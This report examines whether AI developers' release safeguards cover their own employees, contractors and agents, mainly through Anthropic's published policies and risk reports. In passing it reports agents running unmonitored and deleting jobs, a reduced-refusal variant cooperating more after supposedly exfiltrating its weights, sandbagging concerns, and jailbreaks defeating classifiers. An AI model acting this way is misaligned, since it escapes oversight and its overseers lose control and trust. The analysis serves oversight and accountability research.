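# Do AI Developers' Release Safeguards Cover Their Own Staff? What the Companies Say and What Can Be Checked

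## What release safeguards are and how staff use differs from customer use

Release safeguards are the measures an AI developer puts on a model when it offers the model to customers or the public. They exist because a model that can help a student with organic chemistry may also be able to help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. The companies that build the most capable models include Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Their employees and contractors also use the models, often before anyone else does, and the safeguards for customers do not automatically apply to them.

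Staff use means any use of a model by the developer's employees or contractors, whether for research, engineering or office work. It is made possible by internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, who wrote the primer, note that an internal system may differ from its public counterpart in its safeguards, its permissions and who has privileged access to it. As of April 2025, they knew of no public evidence on whether companies ran internal systems with incomplete guardrails. Anthropic has since published a good deal about its own practice.

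Safeguards that start at release do not cover staff use of a model before then, or of a model that is never released. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. In August 2026 the company disclosed "Model 2", which appears to be more powerful than any Claude model on offer and which it had no plans to release, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). To prevent misuse in such cases, a developer has to apply safeguards to its own staff, which is partly why laws and codes in California, New York and the European Union now address internal use.

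### Where each safeguard sits

Refusal training trains a model to decline dangerous requests by adjusting its weights, the very large set of numbers that produce its behaviour. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, it said the baseline for all its earlier models included training to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Because the refusals come from the weights, an engineer who runs the same version as a customer gets the same tendency to refuse. People can still get round the training with prompts called jailbreaks, and a developer can produce a version of the model without it.

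A blocking classifier is a separate model that screens the main model's inputs and outputs in real time and stops those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic built the ones it introduced with Opus 4 from synthetic examples of harmful and harmless exchanges about weapons of mass destruction. It designed them to stop extended, step-by-step help with such weapons, not unrelated harms or single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin. By August 2026, Anthropic's generally released models also had classifiers against prohibited hacking, such as writing malware, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

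A classifier is a separate piece of software that covers only the traffic routed through it, and the developer decides what happens when it flags something. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, shows that these settings can vary widely on a single model. For biological weapons, Anthropic applied real-time classifiers and controlled who could get an exemption to use the model with a safeguard switched off. For hacking, its classifiers sorted traffic into three grades, from prohibited uses such as building computer worms down to everyday work such as looking for vulnerabilities. Anthropic blocked none of this traffic, because the customers were vetted defenders of important software and blocking would have interfered with their work.

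The main technical reason staff use can differ from customer use is that refusal training is part of the model, while a classifier is separate from it. An employee who uses the released model gets its refusal training unless they switch to another version. But an internal tool that connects directly to the model has no classifier until an engineer adds one.

To review logged traffic, the developer stores users' messages and the model's answers, scans the records with software, and has people read some of what the software flags. This can reveal a pattern that no single message would show, but it happens too late to stop the user from getting an answer. It also depends on the log, so the developer cannot review use through an internal route that keeps no record.

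Account checks and bans restrict who can use a model. A developer can refuse service in certain regions, ask customers who they are, and close the accounts of those who abuse the model. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the danger its models pose given the safeguards in place, lists manual vetting of users who receive classifier exemptions among the company's protections. Anthropic also tracks groups it has seen abusing Claude and gives them internal designations, according to its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026). For employees, hiring takes the place of the account check, and the closest equivalent to a ban is losing access or the job.

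A usage policy is the developer's published rules on what people may do with its models. The developer needs the other measures to notice breaches and act on them. Anthropic applied its policy even to the small group of partners who received Mythos Preview. Customers accept such rules as a condition of service, but employees work under a contract and internal rules that may or may not repeat them.

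Security around the weights, unlike these safeguards, aims to prevent theft of the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's classifiers, logs or account checks. At the launch of Opus 4, Anthropic described more than 100 controls against this. One requires two people to authorise access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them, so copying such large files would take either a long time or a conspicuous amount of bandwidth. These controls apply directly to employees, who are the people with legitimate access to those computers. But they do not restrict an employee who asks the model a dangerous question through an ordinary internal tool, because that does not require direct access to the weights.

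### Which version of the model

"The model" can mean several things inside a developer. The simplest is the released version that customers use. Staff may use it through the same app as customers, with every safeguard, or through an internal connection with fewer safeguards.

Staff also use models that have not yet been released. According to Anthropic's February report, the company usually deploys its frontier models internally before releasing them outside. It did so with Mythos Preview, making an early version available for internal use on 24 February 2026, 42 days before announcing the model on 7 April. Staff were not the only users throughout that period. According to a forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, which draws on Anthropic's own statements, many of the launch partners had already used the model for several weeks by the announcement. Before opening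 the model to wide internal use, Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, of the model's own conduct, and in particular whether it might damage the company's systems. A model can pass such a review without anyone having checked whether an employee might misuse it.

A model also keeps changing before release. Developers save snapshots during training, and the snapshot staff use in the first week may behave differently from the one customers eventually get. Test results for the final version are therefore weaker evidence than they seem of how the earlier snapshots that employees used behaved.

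Some models are never intended for release. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions for its own use and that Model 2 is one of these. Staff use it heavily for coding, for work by automated agents and for generating data. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, collects figures on its capability. On a test of finding the root cause of problems Anthropic's researchers had already solved, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3. The gap was only about 1.5 points on the company's broader index of capability. The company first put Model 2 to limited use in places with better controls. It had not run the full set of pre-release tests on the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). That is understandable when no release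 is planned, but release is normally what prompts a developer to finish its tests and attach its safeguards.

The last kind is the reduced-refusal model, which developers often call "helpful-only" and have trained or configured to refuse little or nothing. Such models are useful for testing because a tester can't find out what a model knows about pathogens, for example, if it declines to answer. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview when experts probed its knowledge of biological weapons and in trials that measured how much it helped people with difficult laboratory protocols. The company describes that version as having no safeguards. A reduced-refusal model can also be a variant of any of the other kinds. In its February report, Anthropic separately assessed a reduced-refusal version of Opus 4.6, which was then its most capable released model.

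### Who counts as staff

Researchers who test for dangerous capabilities have the strongest case for an exemption, because they need to see what the model does without its safeguards. Most engineers don't need that. They use the model to write and run code, and the risk comes more from what it can access, such as source code and computing clusters, than from its answers. Office staff in law, finance or sales mostly need what an ordinary business customer needs. It is hard to see why an accountant should have a version that answers questions about nerve agents. The work these three groups do doesn't require a developer to give them all the same access.

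Contractors are hard to class as either staff or customers because they often work for another company, which may have hired and screened them. Anthropic engages workers through data work platforms to compare the model's answers, evaluate its safety and try to break its defences, and there may be many of these workers. A computer system can still treat them as internal users. In one case, a flag meant for internal use switched off Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers on contractors' traffic.

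Automated agents are the newest group. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, running programs and using other tools, and any of the people above can start one. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview says that staff used the model extensively as an agent, in some settings without frequent human involvement. Agents can also start other agents. Mowshowitz recounts a case from the August report in which an employee whose use Anthropic did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others, which ran without permission checks or monitoring because of some old instructions. The company noticed after an agent deleted a number of other jobs, apparently by accident. The agents got their settings from the person and the instructions that launched them, not from any decision to exempt them, so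 a rule about employees has to specify how it applies to the agents they start.

Some people outside Anthropic also use its models without all the standard safeguards that ordinary customers get. Anthropic gives versions with reduced safeguards to outside evaluators who test its models' hacking abilities and to some early-access partners. Partners with access to Mythos 5 use it without cyber safeguards.

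### One request through two accounts

Suppose a customer of Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic offers to the general public, asks for help with a difficult step in growing a dangerous pathogen. A classifier first checks the request. If the classifier flags it, the customer is visibly switched to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Otherwise, the request reaches Fable 5, which may decline because of its refusal training. If Fable 5 starts to answer, a classifier checks the output too. A later review of the logs may still catch the exchange, and Anthropic can restrict or ban the customer's account.

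Now suppose, without assuming any bad intent by the company, that an employee at a developer types the same words. The employee signs in with a work identity and picks a model from a list. If the employee picks the released model in the public app, the request may take the same path as a customer's. If the employee uses an internal tool, the request may bypass the classifiers, or it may pass through a classifier that is set to ignore this account. Refusal training is then the only safeguard left that could stop the answer, and it is gone too if the employee picked a reduced-refusal version. The two safeguards are independent, so a developer could keep the classifiers running in front of a reduced-refusal model, which would still block the worst material, or it could remove both.

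What happens after staff use a model depends on what is logged and what reviewers look for. In April 2026 Anthropic described software that reviewed the traffic of most internal users. It concentrated on coding agents, while conversations without tools were mostly covered by a sample of 0.02 per cent of all traffic. The software was meant to detect misbehaviour by the model, and Anthropic put intentional misuse by people outside the scope of that assessment. The company may well have other ways of catching an employee with bad intentions, but the fact that this system monitors staff use does not show that it is one of them.

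By 31 August the company had extended the monitoring to most other internal work by agents running on its frontier models. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations than the ones it had just introduced. Those mitigations concern agents that escape their test environments or reach the internet unexpectedly, and have little to do with pathogens. But the company would not need these controls unless employees could run less protected agents by accident.

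## How to tell what a statement about staff covers

A developer can truthfully say that its safeguards apply to its employees even if no classifier screens most of their use of its models. "Safeguards" may refer only to refusal training, "employees" may exclude contractors, and the statement may cover only the models on sale. To find such gaps, a reader can ask which safeguards, model versions, people, and tools or routes of access the statement covers, what exemptions exist and who grants them, and what evidence the company offers.

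Researchers who want fuller reporting ask developers for much the same information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies disclose what safety measures cover their internal models, how those models relate to the public ones, who has access and what rules staff must follow.

### The six questions

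The company sentences quoted under this heading are all invented.

"Our safeguards apply to employees" leaves unclear which safeguards the company means. It would be true even if the only safeguard for staff were the released model's refusal training, or a request that they follow the usage policy. A better statement names the measure and its effect: "The classifiers that stop customers from getting help with biological weapons also stop employees, at the same settings." The word "stop" matters because a classifier can run without blocking anything, as Anthropic's did for hacking requests to Mythos Preview.

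"Employees use our models with the same protections as customers" doesn't establish what protections apply to unreleased models, because customers have no access to those. The company could cover them by writing: "The classifiers run on every version that staff can use, including training snapshots, models we do not plan to release and versions trained to refuse less." The phrase "internally deployed models" would not be clear enough, because researchers define it in different ways. Stix and colleagues mean systems available only inside the developer, which leaves out a released model that staff use without its classifiers. Charnock and colleagues include released models, but only where the developer uses them for privileged tasks such as AI research or generating training data, so an accountant's chat with the model would not count. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting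 for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, include unreleased models, plus released ones that have greater capabilities, wider access or weaker filters inside the company.

It is easier to specify who is covered. "All employees are subject to our classifiers" leaves unclear whether the classifiers also apply to agents and to contractors, who may outnumber employees. A clearer statement would be "The classifiers cover employees, contractors we hire directly or through another company, and any agent that one of them starts." Ideally the company would also report the approximate number of employees and contractors with each level of access, as Delaney and colleagues recommend.

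A statement that covers all staff may still cover only one tool. If a company writes that "our internal assistant runs behind the same classifiers as our public product", an engineer may still be able to reach the model without those classifiers through a script, a coding tool or a research cluster. A full answer would say, "Every staff request passes through the classifiers, whichever tool sends it, except on one research cluster where 40 people can run the weights directly." The exception makes this answer more believable, because anyone who can load the weights can run the model without a classifier. A company that reports no exceptions should explain how it prevents this.

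A typical reassuring statement about exemptions might be "Only staff with a legitimate need can use the models without classifiers." Readers can't learn from this who judges the need, whether staff have to request an exemption, how many people have one or when it ends. A statement that covers these points would be "The head of safeguards approves each exemption for a named person and task. It ends after 90 days, and 200 employees held one on 1 October." The count should be of people, not approvals, since a single approval may cover a whole team or type of account.

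Readers can also check whether a statement gives evidence that the controls work. "We regularly test our internal controls" would be true even if the controls failed every test. A company with evidence could write: "In September an outside firm sent 1,000 dangerous test requests from ordinary employee and contractor accounts. The classifiers stopped 968, and the firm published its results without needing our approval." Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders without access to the models and the systems around them can find it hard to confirm a company's report about internal use.

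An outside assessment helps, but readers need to check its terms and its subject. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to internal models and non-public information. The companies could not veto the public report, but they could redact non-public details, and they could withdraw without any announcement until they had approved the use of their information. METR flagged redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. The pilot also concerned AI agents that might act without permission, so a good result would be little evidence that a classifier stops an employee who asks for help with a weapon.

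### How one sentence fits three coverage figures

Suppose a firm has 4,000 employees and exempts 200 of them from its classifiers. The classifiers then cover 95 per cent of employees. But if the exempt group produces half the traffic, the classifiers screen only the other half. The average exempt employee would then send 19 times as much traffic as the average colleague without an exemption, which is plausible if the exempt group runs agents all day and everyone else asks the occasional question.

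Now add 20,000 contractors who use the models without classifiers. The number of people covered is still 3,800, but the total is now 24,000.

| What the firm counts | Covered | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 3,800 | 4,000 | 95% |
| Employees' traffic | half | all | 50% |
| Employees and contractors | 3,800 | 24,000 | about 16% |

The sentence "our classifiers apply to staff" is consistent with all three figures because it gives no quantity. It resembles what psychologists call a bare plural generic, a sentence that attributes something to a group without specifying how many members it is true of. Whether people accept such a sentence is a poor guide to that number. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Mosquitos carry the West Nile virus", which sounds right although only about 1 per cent of mosquitos do, while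 "Canadians are right-handed" sounds wrong even though it is true of about 80 per cent. A reader who finds a company's general sentence reasonable has therefore learned almost nothing about its coverage.

Which figure matters most depends on the risk. Insider misuse may take only one person, so the number of people the classifiers don't cover matters more than the percentage they do. In the example, that number is 200 if the firm counts only employees and 20,200 if it includes contractors. The share of traffic screened is a better measure of the chance that any dangerous answer gets through, but the firm would have to include contractors' traffic too. If contractors sent as much traffic as all the employees together, the classifiers would screen only 25 per cent of the total.

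The firm could also count staff use by model. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers disclose what share of the computing used to run models internally goes to internally deployed models. If a company promised classifiers only on released models, a similar breakdown between released and unreleased models would show how much staff use the promise didn't cover.

### Verbs, lists and small print

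How firmly a statement commits a company depends partly on its verb. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and ranks their wording by strength. The strongest wording is "must", "will" and the plain present tense, as in "we apply". Next come "intend to" and "aim to", then "may", "could" and "consider", and finally words that only recommend.

If a company writes "we apply classifiers to staff use" in a standing policy, it breaks its word when it switches them off. Writing "we may apply classifiers to staff use" lets it keep its word whether or not it uses them. "Measures may include classifiers" is looser still, because the company could take several other measures, never use a classifier, and remain consistent with the sentence. Without the "may", the list would bind the company to some extent, since Zhu treats items after "including" as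 part of the commitment, but items after "such as" only as illustrations.

A qualifier can weaken a strong verb. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes phrases such as "as appropriate" and "when available and feasible" from what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind say about outside testing. A company that says "We apply classifiers to staff use as appropriate" promises little more than one that says it "may" apply them, unless it explains who decides what is appropriate and on what grounds.

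A company that says it "may" apply a safeguard to its own staff has not given an assurance that it will. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks and scored "we may consider" lower than "we will", because outsiders cannot use a discretionary promise to predict what a company will do or to check whether it has done it. They accept that discretion may be pragmatic when the technology is so uncertain, and flexibility may be sensible for staff use too.

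Scope clauses and footnotes can narrow a promise just as much. For example, a hypothetical company's framework might say, "We apply our deployment safeguards to all internal use." Ten pages later, it defines internal use as "research use of a covered model", and a footnote defines a covered model as one that "our tests have placed above the high-risk threshold". Together, these passages promise safeguards only when researchers use a model that the company has already tested and found to be high-risk. The headline sentence is still accurate under the company's definition, but it doesn't cover the sales team or anyone using a snapshot that the company has yet to test.

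Conditions like this are a normal part of safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a key part of the frameworks as "if-then commitments", which take effect when a model reaches a set level of capability. Footnotes can matter too. Zhu found a footnote in the second version of OpenAI's framework that ordinarily exempts models from additional safety measures if they are derived from a model below the "High" threshold. OpenAI's twelve-item list of changes did not mention it.

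### How much weight each kind of document carries

When two statements are equally specific, the kind of document helps to decide which deserves more weight. As promises, they rank roughly as follows.

1. A legal compliance document, which a developer writes to meet a legal duty. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The law holds the company to its plan but sets no minimum standard for that plan, so the promise may be enforceable and still modest.
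2. A safety framework that the company publishes voluntarily. It contains standing commitments, but the company can revise them. If the company also uses the framework to comply with the law, it belongs in the first category.
3. A risk report. It describes the safeguards in place at a certain date and usually contains more detail than a framework, but a description does not oblige the company to keep them.
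4. A model report, often called a system card. It covers one model at one point in time. For models that never reach the market there may be no such report: under the EU's rules, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), the main documentation of internal systems is the high-level framework.
5. A survey answer. Someone outside the company chose the question, which makes it harder to avoid, but a ticked box leaves most of the six questions open.
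6. A blog post. The company can choose its subject, simplify it for the public and edit the page later. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives readers some protection here.

A recent risk report is the best source for what staff can do today, because its purpose is to describe current practice. But the level of detail can matter more than the type of document. A blog post in which a company gives the number of exempt employees, the date and the tools they use is more informative than a framework's commitment to "appropriate safeguards".

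Every statement also needs a date and, for a framework, a version number. Zhu examined eight revisions for which the developers had published some account of the changes. Readers could not properly identify 64 per cent of the 392 material changes from the company's account, including 30 per cent for which the account did not indicate even the type of commitment affected. Across all twelve revisions studied, including four without any account, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere.

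The exact percentages depend on judgement. Zhu coded the changes with help from language models but no second human coder, and the models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. Those borderline cases don't affect the practical lesson, which is to keep a copy of any promise about staff that one relies on. Zhu also found nine files that companies had replaced at the same web address or under the same version label, two of them with material changes.

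### What silence shows

A company that has published nothing about contractors has made no public commitment about them, but it may still run classifiers on all their traffic. Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer may manage risks better than its published documents suggest, and that detailed commitments can expose it to legal liability. A malicious insider could also use a detailed account of the controls to get round them, so Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers send information about insider threats to regulators in a confidential annex.

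A company can state that its classifiers cover contractors without revealing how they work, so that reason does not justify complete silence. When a company leaves out a relevant subject without explanation, readers cannot tell a deliberate omission from a gap in its assessment, as Delaney and colleagues also note. The accurate finding in that case is that the company has not said whether its classifiers cover contractors, not that they don't.

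A reader should check the company's other documents before concluding that a commitment is missing. When Anthropic revised its safety framework in 2026, it moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document, and Zhu found that Anthropic's account of the revision did not connect the two documents. Someone who read only the new framework could have concluded that Anthropic had dropped the commitments.

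If a company really has removed a commitment, the earlier version shows that it made the promise and later withdrew it, which is more informative than if it had never addressed the subject. The safeguard may still be in place, but the company can now stop using it without breaking a published commitment.

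## What Anthropic has said about safeguards on its employees' use

In May 2025, Anthropic's safety framework defined deployment safeguards as covering employees as well as customers, but the detailed rules in the same document allowed different protections for internal use. Anthropic later published figures on who could use its models without the blocking classifiers, but did not specify whether the figures included its own staff. By July 2026, the framework no longer contained the sentence about employees.

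### The 2025 definition and the rules beneath it

Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023. Until 2026 it was built around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Each level had a Security Standard, to prevent theft of the model weights, and a Deployment Standard, to prevent misuse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined Deployment Standards as measures to ensure safe use by external users and by "internal users (i.e., our employees)". That wording probably dates from October 2024, when Anthropic redefined the levels. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that redefinition and lists no change to the wording in its entries for the two 2025 revisions.

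The definition answers only one of the six questions, the one about people, and only partly. It mentions employees but not contractors or the agents that staff start. It describes the safeguards as "technical, operational, and policy measures", which could mean a classifier or a rule in a staff handbook. The stated aim is safe use by both groups, which doesn't require the same safeguards for both. The remaining answers depend on what each level required.

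ASL-2, the baseline, included refusal training, automated detection of misuse, enforcement of the usage policy and channels for reporting vulnerabilities. The policy's summary of this level does not distinguish between customers and employees. The stricter ASL-3 Deployment Standard applied once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or once Anthropic could not rule this out. A model that could do the work of a junior AI researcher triggered the Security Standard but not the Deployment Standard, even though such a model would be most useful inside the company.

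Anthropic had to meet seven criteria under the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. Five concern the system as a whole: mapping the threats, building several layers of defence, fixing jailbreaks quickly, monitoring whether the safeguards work, and covering models that run on a partner's infrastructure. The other two, on testing and on trusted users, are the most relevant to staff.

The testing criterion required Anthropic to show that people acting as attackers would be highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help from "any generally accessible systems". An internal tool is not generally accessible, so Anthropic could meet this criterion without testing one. The trusted-user criterion allowed it to share a model with reduced safeguards if it set rules for when to do so and showed that other controls gave "equivalent levels of assurance". The criterion's examples of such controls were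 vetting, secure access, monitoring, logging and an incident plan.

Neither criterion names employees, but in its summary of the October 2024 revision, Anthropic groups internal use with safety testing and trusted users. For all three, it would require "a combination of access controls and monitoring" instead of the intensive testing it required for general access.

So the detailed ASL-3 criteria followed the definition only loosely. The standard still covered employees, since Anthropic had to guard against misuse by them, but it could do so through access controls and monitoring. The criteria did not specify which controls applied to staff or who approved an exemption. Someone who read only the definition could easily have concluded that employees worked behind the same classifiers as customers, which the rules did not require.

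There is a reasonable case for treating employees differently from outside users. A company knows who its employees are, can log what they do and can dismiss them, so it may be able to get the same assurance without a classifier. Some use without safeguards was also unavoidable, because the policy required Anthropic to test model versions without refusal training.

Anthropic's (2026) page of policy updates includes a plan from October 2024, labeled non-binding, that tied standard safeguards to how people accessed its models rather than who they were. These safeguards would apply to general access, such as the Claude.ai app and the API that connects customers' software to the models. In cases such as safety testing, the company would adjust them after judging how trustworthy a partner was and how beneficial its project was.

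### The exemptions of May 2025

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes exemptions from the classifiers for people whose legitimate scientific work overlaps with dangerous subjects. The company gave these exemptions to organisations it already had a relationship with, after checking that they were legitimate, had basic security and had kept to its usage policy. It continued to monitor these organisations and reserved the right to turn the classifiers back on.

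Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says the company lets some users use models whose output the real-time classifiers don't restrict, when their "legitimate business needs" require it. A person vets these users.

Both descriptions fit a customer much better than an employee, since Anthropic has no need to check that it is itself a legitimate organisation. Yet Anthropic listed this system as its way of meeting the trusted-user criterion, the criterion closest to covering internal use. In describing the system, Anthropic explains how a drug company gets an exemption but not how one of its own engineers does.

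Part of the explanation is that Anthropic took ASL-3 to require significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, not on every path. It was most worried about a publicly available jailbreak that works on nearly any question in a field, because an attacker could use it to get help with dozens of questions over weeks or months. Employees with authorised access need no jailbreak, but they are few compared with the public. Anthropic used a similar argument about small numbers when it left sophisticated insiders out of its security standard the same month.

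How reassuring that is depends on how many people have internal access and how much more help an unguarded model gives each of them. The safeguards report has some evidence on the second point. Anthropic had invited the public to attack an earlier version of its classifiers, using eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four managed all eight, and those four spent an estimated 50 hours each on average. The successful jailbreaks also produced less detailed answers, averaging about 4.8 across the eight questions on Anthropic's scoring, which counts relevant details, compared with about 7.0 for a helpful-only model.

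The gap in detail is probably smaller than these scores suggest, because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, and on one question they beat the helpful-only model. Anthropic also warned that the classifiers it deployed were different from those in the challenge and smaller. The hours participants spent are more informative than the scores, because someone with both an exemption and a reduced-refusal model gets the fuller answers without that work. A single malicious insider could therefore matter more than a single malicious customer.

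### Whom the February 2026 figures count

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report was the first in this series of documents to give figures for the exemptions. The exemptions apply to the classifiers against chemical and biological weapons on its more capable models.

| Who can use models without these classifiers | How many | What Anthropic relies on instead |
|---|---|---|
| A major life sciences company | Up to 10,000 exemptions | Manual vetting |
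| US government users of Claude Gov, a version for classified work | No set limit | Security clearances and isolated, accredited networks |
| Other exempt users | A few hundred in total | Manual vetting |
| Anthropic's own employees | No separate figure | Not covered in the passage on exemptions |

The government row could cover the most people. Anthropic is willing to serve as many authorised users as it has capacity for, and notes that millions of people hold US Secret or Top Secret clearances.

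It is unclear whether the "few hundred total users" include any Anthropic employees. Taken literally, "total" should include them, which would mean that at most a few hundred employees were exempt and the rest worked behind the classifiers. That would be a strong safeguard, and it would be surprising that Anthropic didn't explain it.

The surrounding text suggests that Anthropic was counting only outsiders. The company explains exemptions as a way to meet users' business needs. Its examples of how an attacker might exploit one are posing as a trusted customer and stealing a trusted customer's key. It also expects to grant more exemptions over time, which sounds like a forecast about customers. If this reading is right, any number of employees could have been exempt, up to the whole workforce. At least some probably were, since Anthropic tested reduced-refusal models for dangerous knowledge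 of biology.

The "total" count almost certainly left out contractors who were using the models without biological-weapons classifiers in February because an internal-use flag had turned the classifiers off for their traffic. The Next Web reported that this lapse lasted eleven months.

Anthropic's published list of ways an attacker might get sustained help with a weapon also omits an employee who simply asks the model through an internal tool. The list covers public jailbreaks, private ones, jailbreaks bought on the black market, abused exemptions, two kinds of theft of the weights, and innocent-looking questions. However, for public safety reasons, the company removed one entry from the list and a whole section on its safeguards, either of which could deal with employees. The published version supports the conclusion that Anthropic has not told the public how it handles this case, but not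 that it has ignored it.

The February report also describes how Anthropic grants exemptions at large customers. Since 19 November 2025 it has granted them to individuals rather than to whole organisations at once. Anthropic still reviews the organisation's security as a whole, but only employees who demonstrably need access get it. In the same month it began to ask whether a customer's work could substantially increase the overall risk of harm. Anthropic is itself a large organisation in which some people need unguarded models and most do not, so limiting access to those who need it would make sense there too. The report's section on exemptions doesn't mention whether Anthropic applies this rule to its own staff.

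One protection in the report does apply to staff. Anthropic runs its automatic systems that screen for misuse, such as bioweapons development, on much of its internal traffic. This addresses insider misuse more directly than the software that looks for misbehaviour by the model, and it fits the combination of access controls and monitoring that the company described in October 2024. But the company calls it monitoring and doesn't claim that it blocks anything.

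### The model with reduced refusals

The same report is unusually open about a kind of model that customers never see. Whenever Anthropic tests a production model, it also trains a variant to refuse less often. Under the heading "Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals", it gives the results of a brief check on one of these. (The introduction to that part of the report describes the model as a version of Opus 4.5, so there is some doubt about which one the results belong to.)

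Anthropic uses such variants to test for dangerous capabilities, to produce training data for the classifiers, and to simulate users with dangerous knowledge in automated tests of other models. It does not "generally" use them for ordinary advice or in Claude Code, its coding tool.

That is more informative about purpose than most statements on internal use. But the adverb leaves room for exceptions, and the description omits how many people can reach these models, who gives permission, and whether any classifier screens their use. The wording could describe a small group of biosecurity testers on a locked-down system, or a much larger group of researchers who pick the variant from a menu and are trusted to use it only for testing.

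The check used automated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. The variant almost never refused openly. The rare exceptions involved suicide methods and the handling of model weights, and Anthropic found them hard to reproduce. The variant seldom refused even when the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model, included an instruction to refuse. A developer that wanted to let ordinary staff use such a model therefore could not restore the missing safeguard with a written instruction, and would need a classifier or a limit on access.

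When Anthropic had the variant grade other models' behaviour, it was much more tolerant of models that went along with harmful requests. The company doesn't generally use it for grading, which is sensible, since a lenient grader would make a poor monitor. The variant was also significantly more cooperative when the instructions described it as having already copied its weights out of the company. Measures of deception and self-preservation rose modestly but stayed within the very low range of other recent Claude models.

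Anthropic was mainly concerned about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. If the variant hid its knowledge of biology, the company would underestimate the danger of the production model. It found no clear sign of sandbagging. Neither this check nor the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview looked at whether a person might misuse the model.

Anthropic lightly trained Claude Gov to refuse less in classified work, then found that in some cases the model also cooperated with kinds of misuse for which the company had not meant to lower refusals. An internal variant made for a narrow job could also become more permissive outside that job, which is a reason to ask about every such model, not only those labelled helpful-only.

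The other internal models that Anthropic listed in February produced training data, scored answers or served research. Anthropic said that none was more capable than Opus 4.6, which customers could also use. That had changed by August. According to Mowshowitz, the August report covered two internal models, of which Model 2 is the more capable. Model 1 is broadly similar to the Mythos models, and Anthropic does not expect to use it widely even inside the company.

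### What version 3 of the policy changed

Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, the day an early version of Mythos Preview became available to staff. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4, which no longer includes the definition of Deployment Standards or the phrase about internal users. The changelog entries after 3.0 don't mention the phrase, so Anthropic probably removed it in the rewrite.

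Anthropic dropped the sentence when it replaced its whole scheme of required standards, which it had come to see as too rigid, with a set of arguments that a developer should be able to make about its safety. Calling this a broken promise about employees would be too strong, because the sentence never guaranteed staff the same safeguards as customers. But it was the only place where the policy put both groups under a common duty, and critics could cite it when asking how Anthropic was keeping employees' use safe. They have less to cite in version 3.4. The October 2024 note on access controls and monitoring for internal use now appears only in the changelog, as a record of a past change rather than a current rule.

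For weapons of a known type, Anthropic now commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers at least as robust as the original ones and "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards". The commitment is firm on quality but doesn't specify whose traffic the classifiers must screen. In its matching recommendation for the whole industry, Anthropic says developers should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe through "product surfaces" or stolen weights. A product surface is a place where customers use the model, such as an app, so the phrase doesn't cover internal tools.

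Employees do appear further down, in a row about AI that can automate research. There Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. The developer would have to account for internal tools that are "less restricted than product surfaces", and would probably also need an internal usage policy, with controls or monitoring to stop people from bypassing it. The recommendation covers contractors and employees, including the chief executive.

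This is the most complete wording about people in any version of the policy, but it appears in the column of recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own. It also applies only if Anthropic judges either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or that AI has contributed to a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

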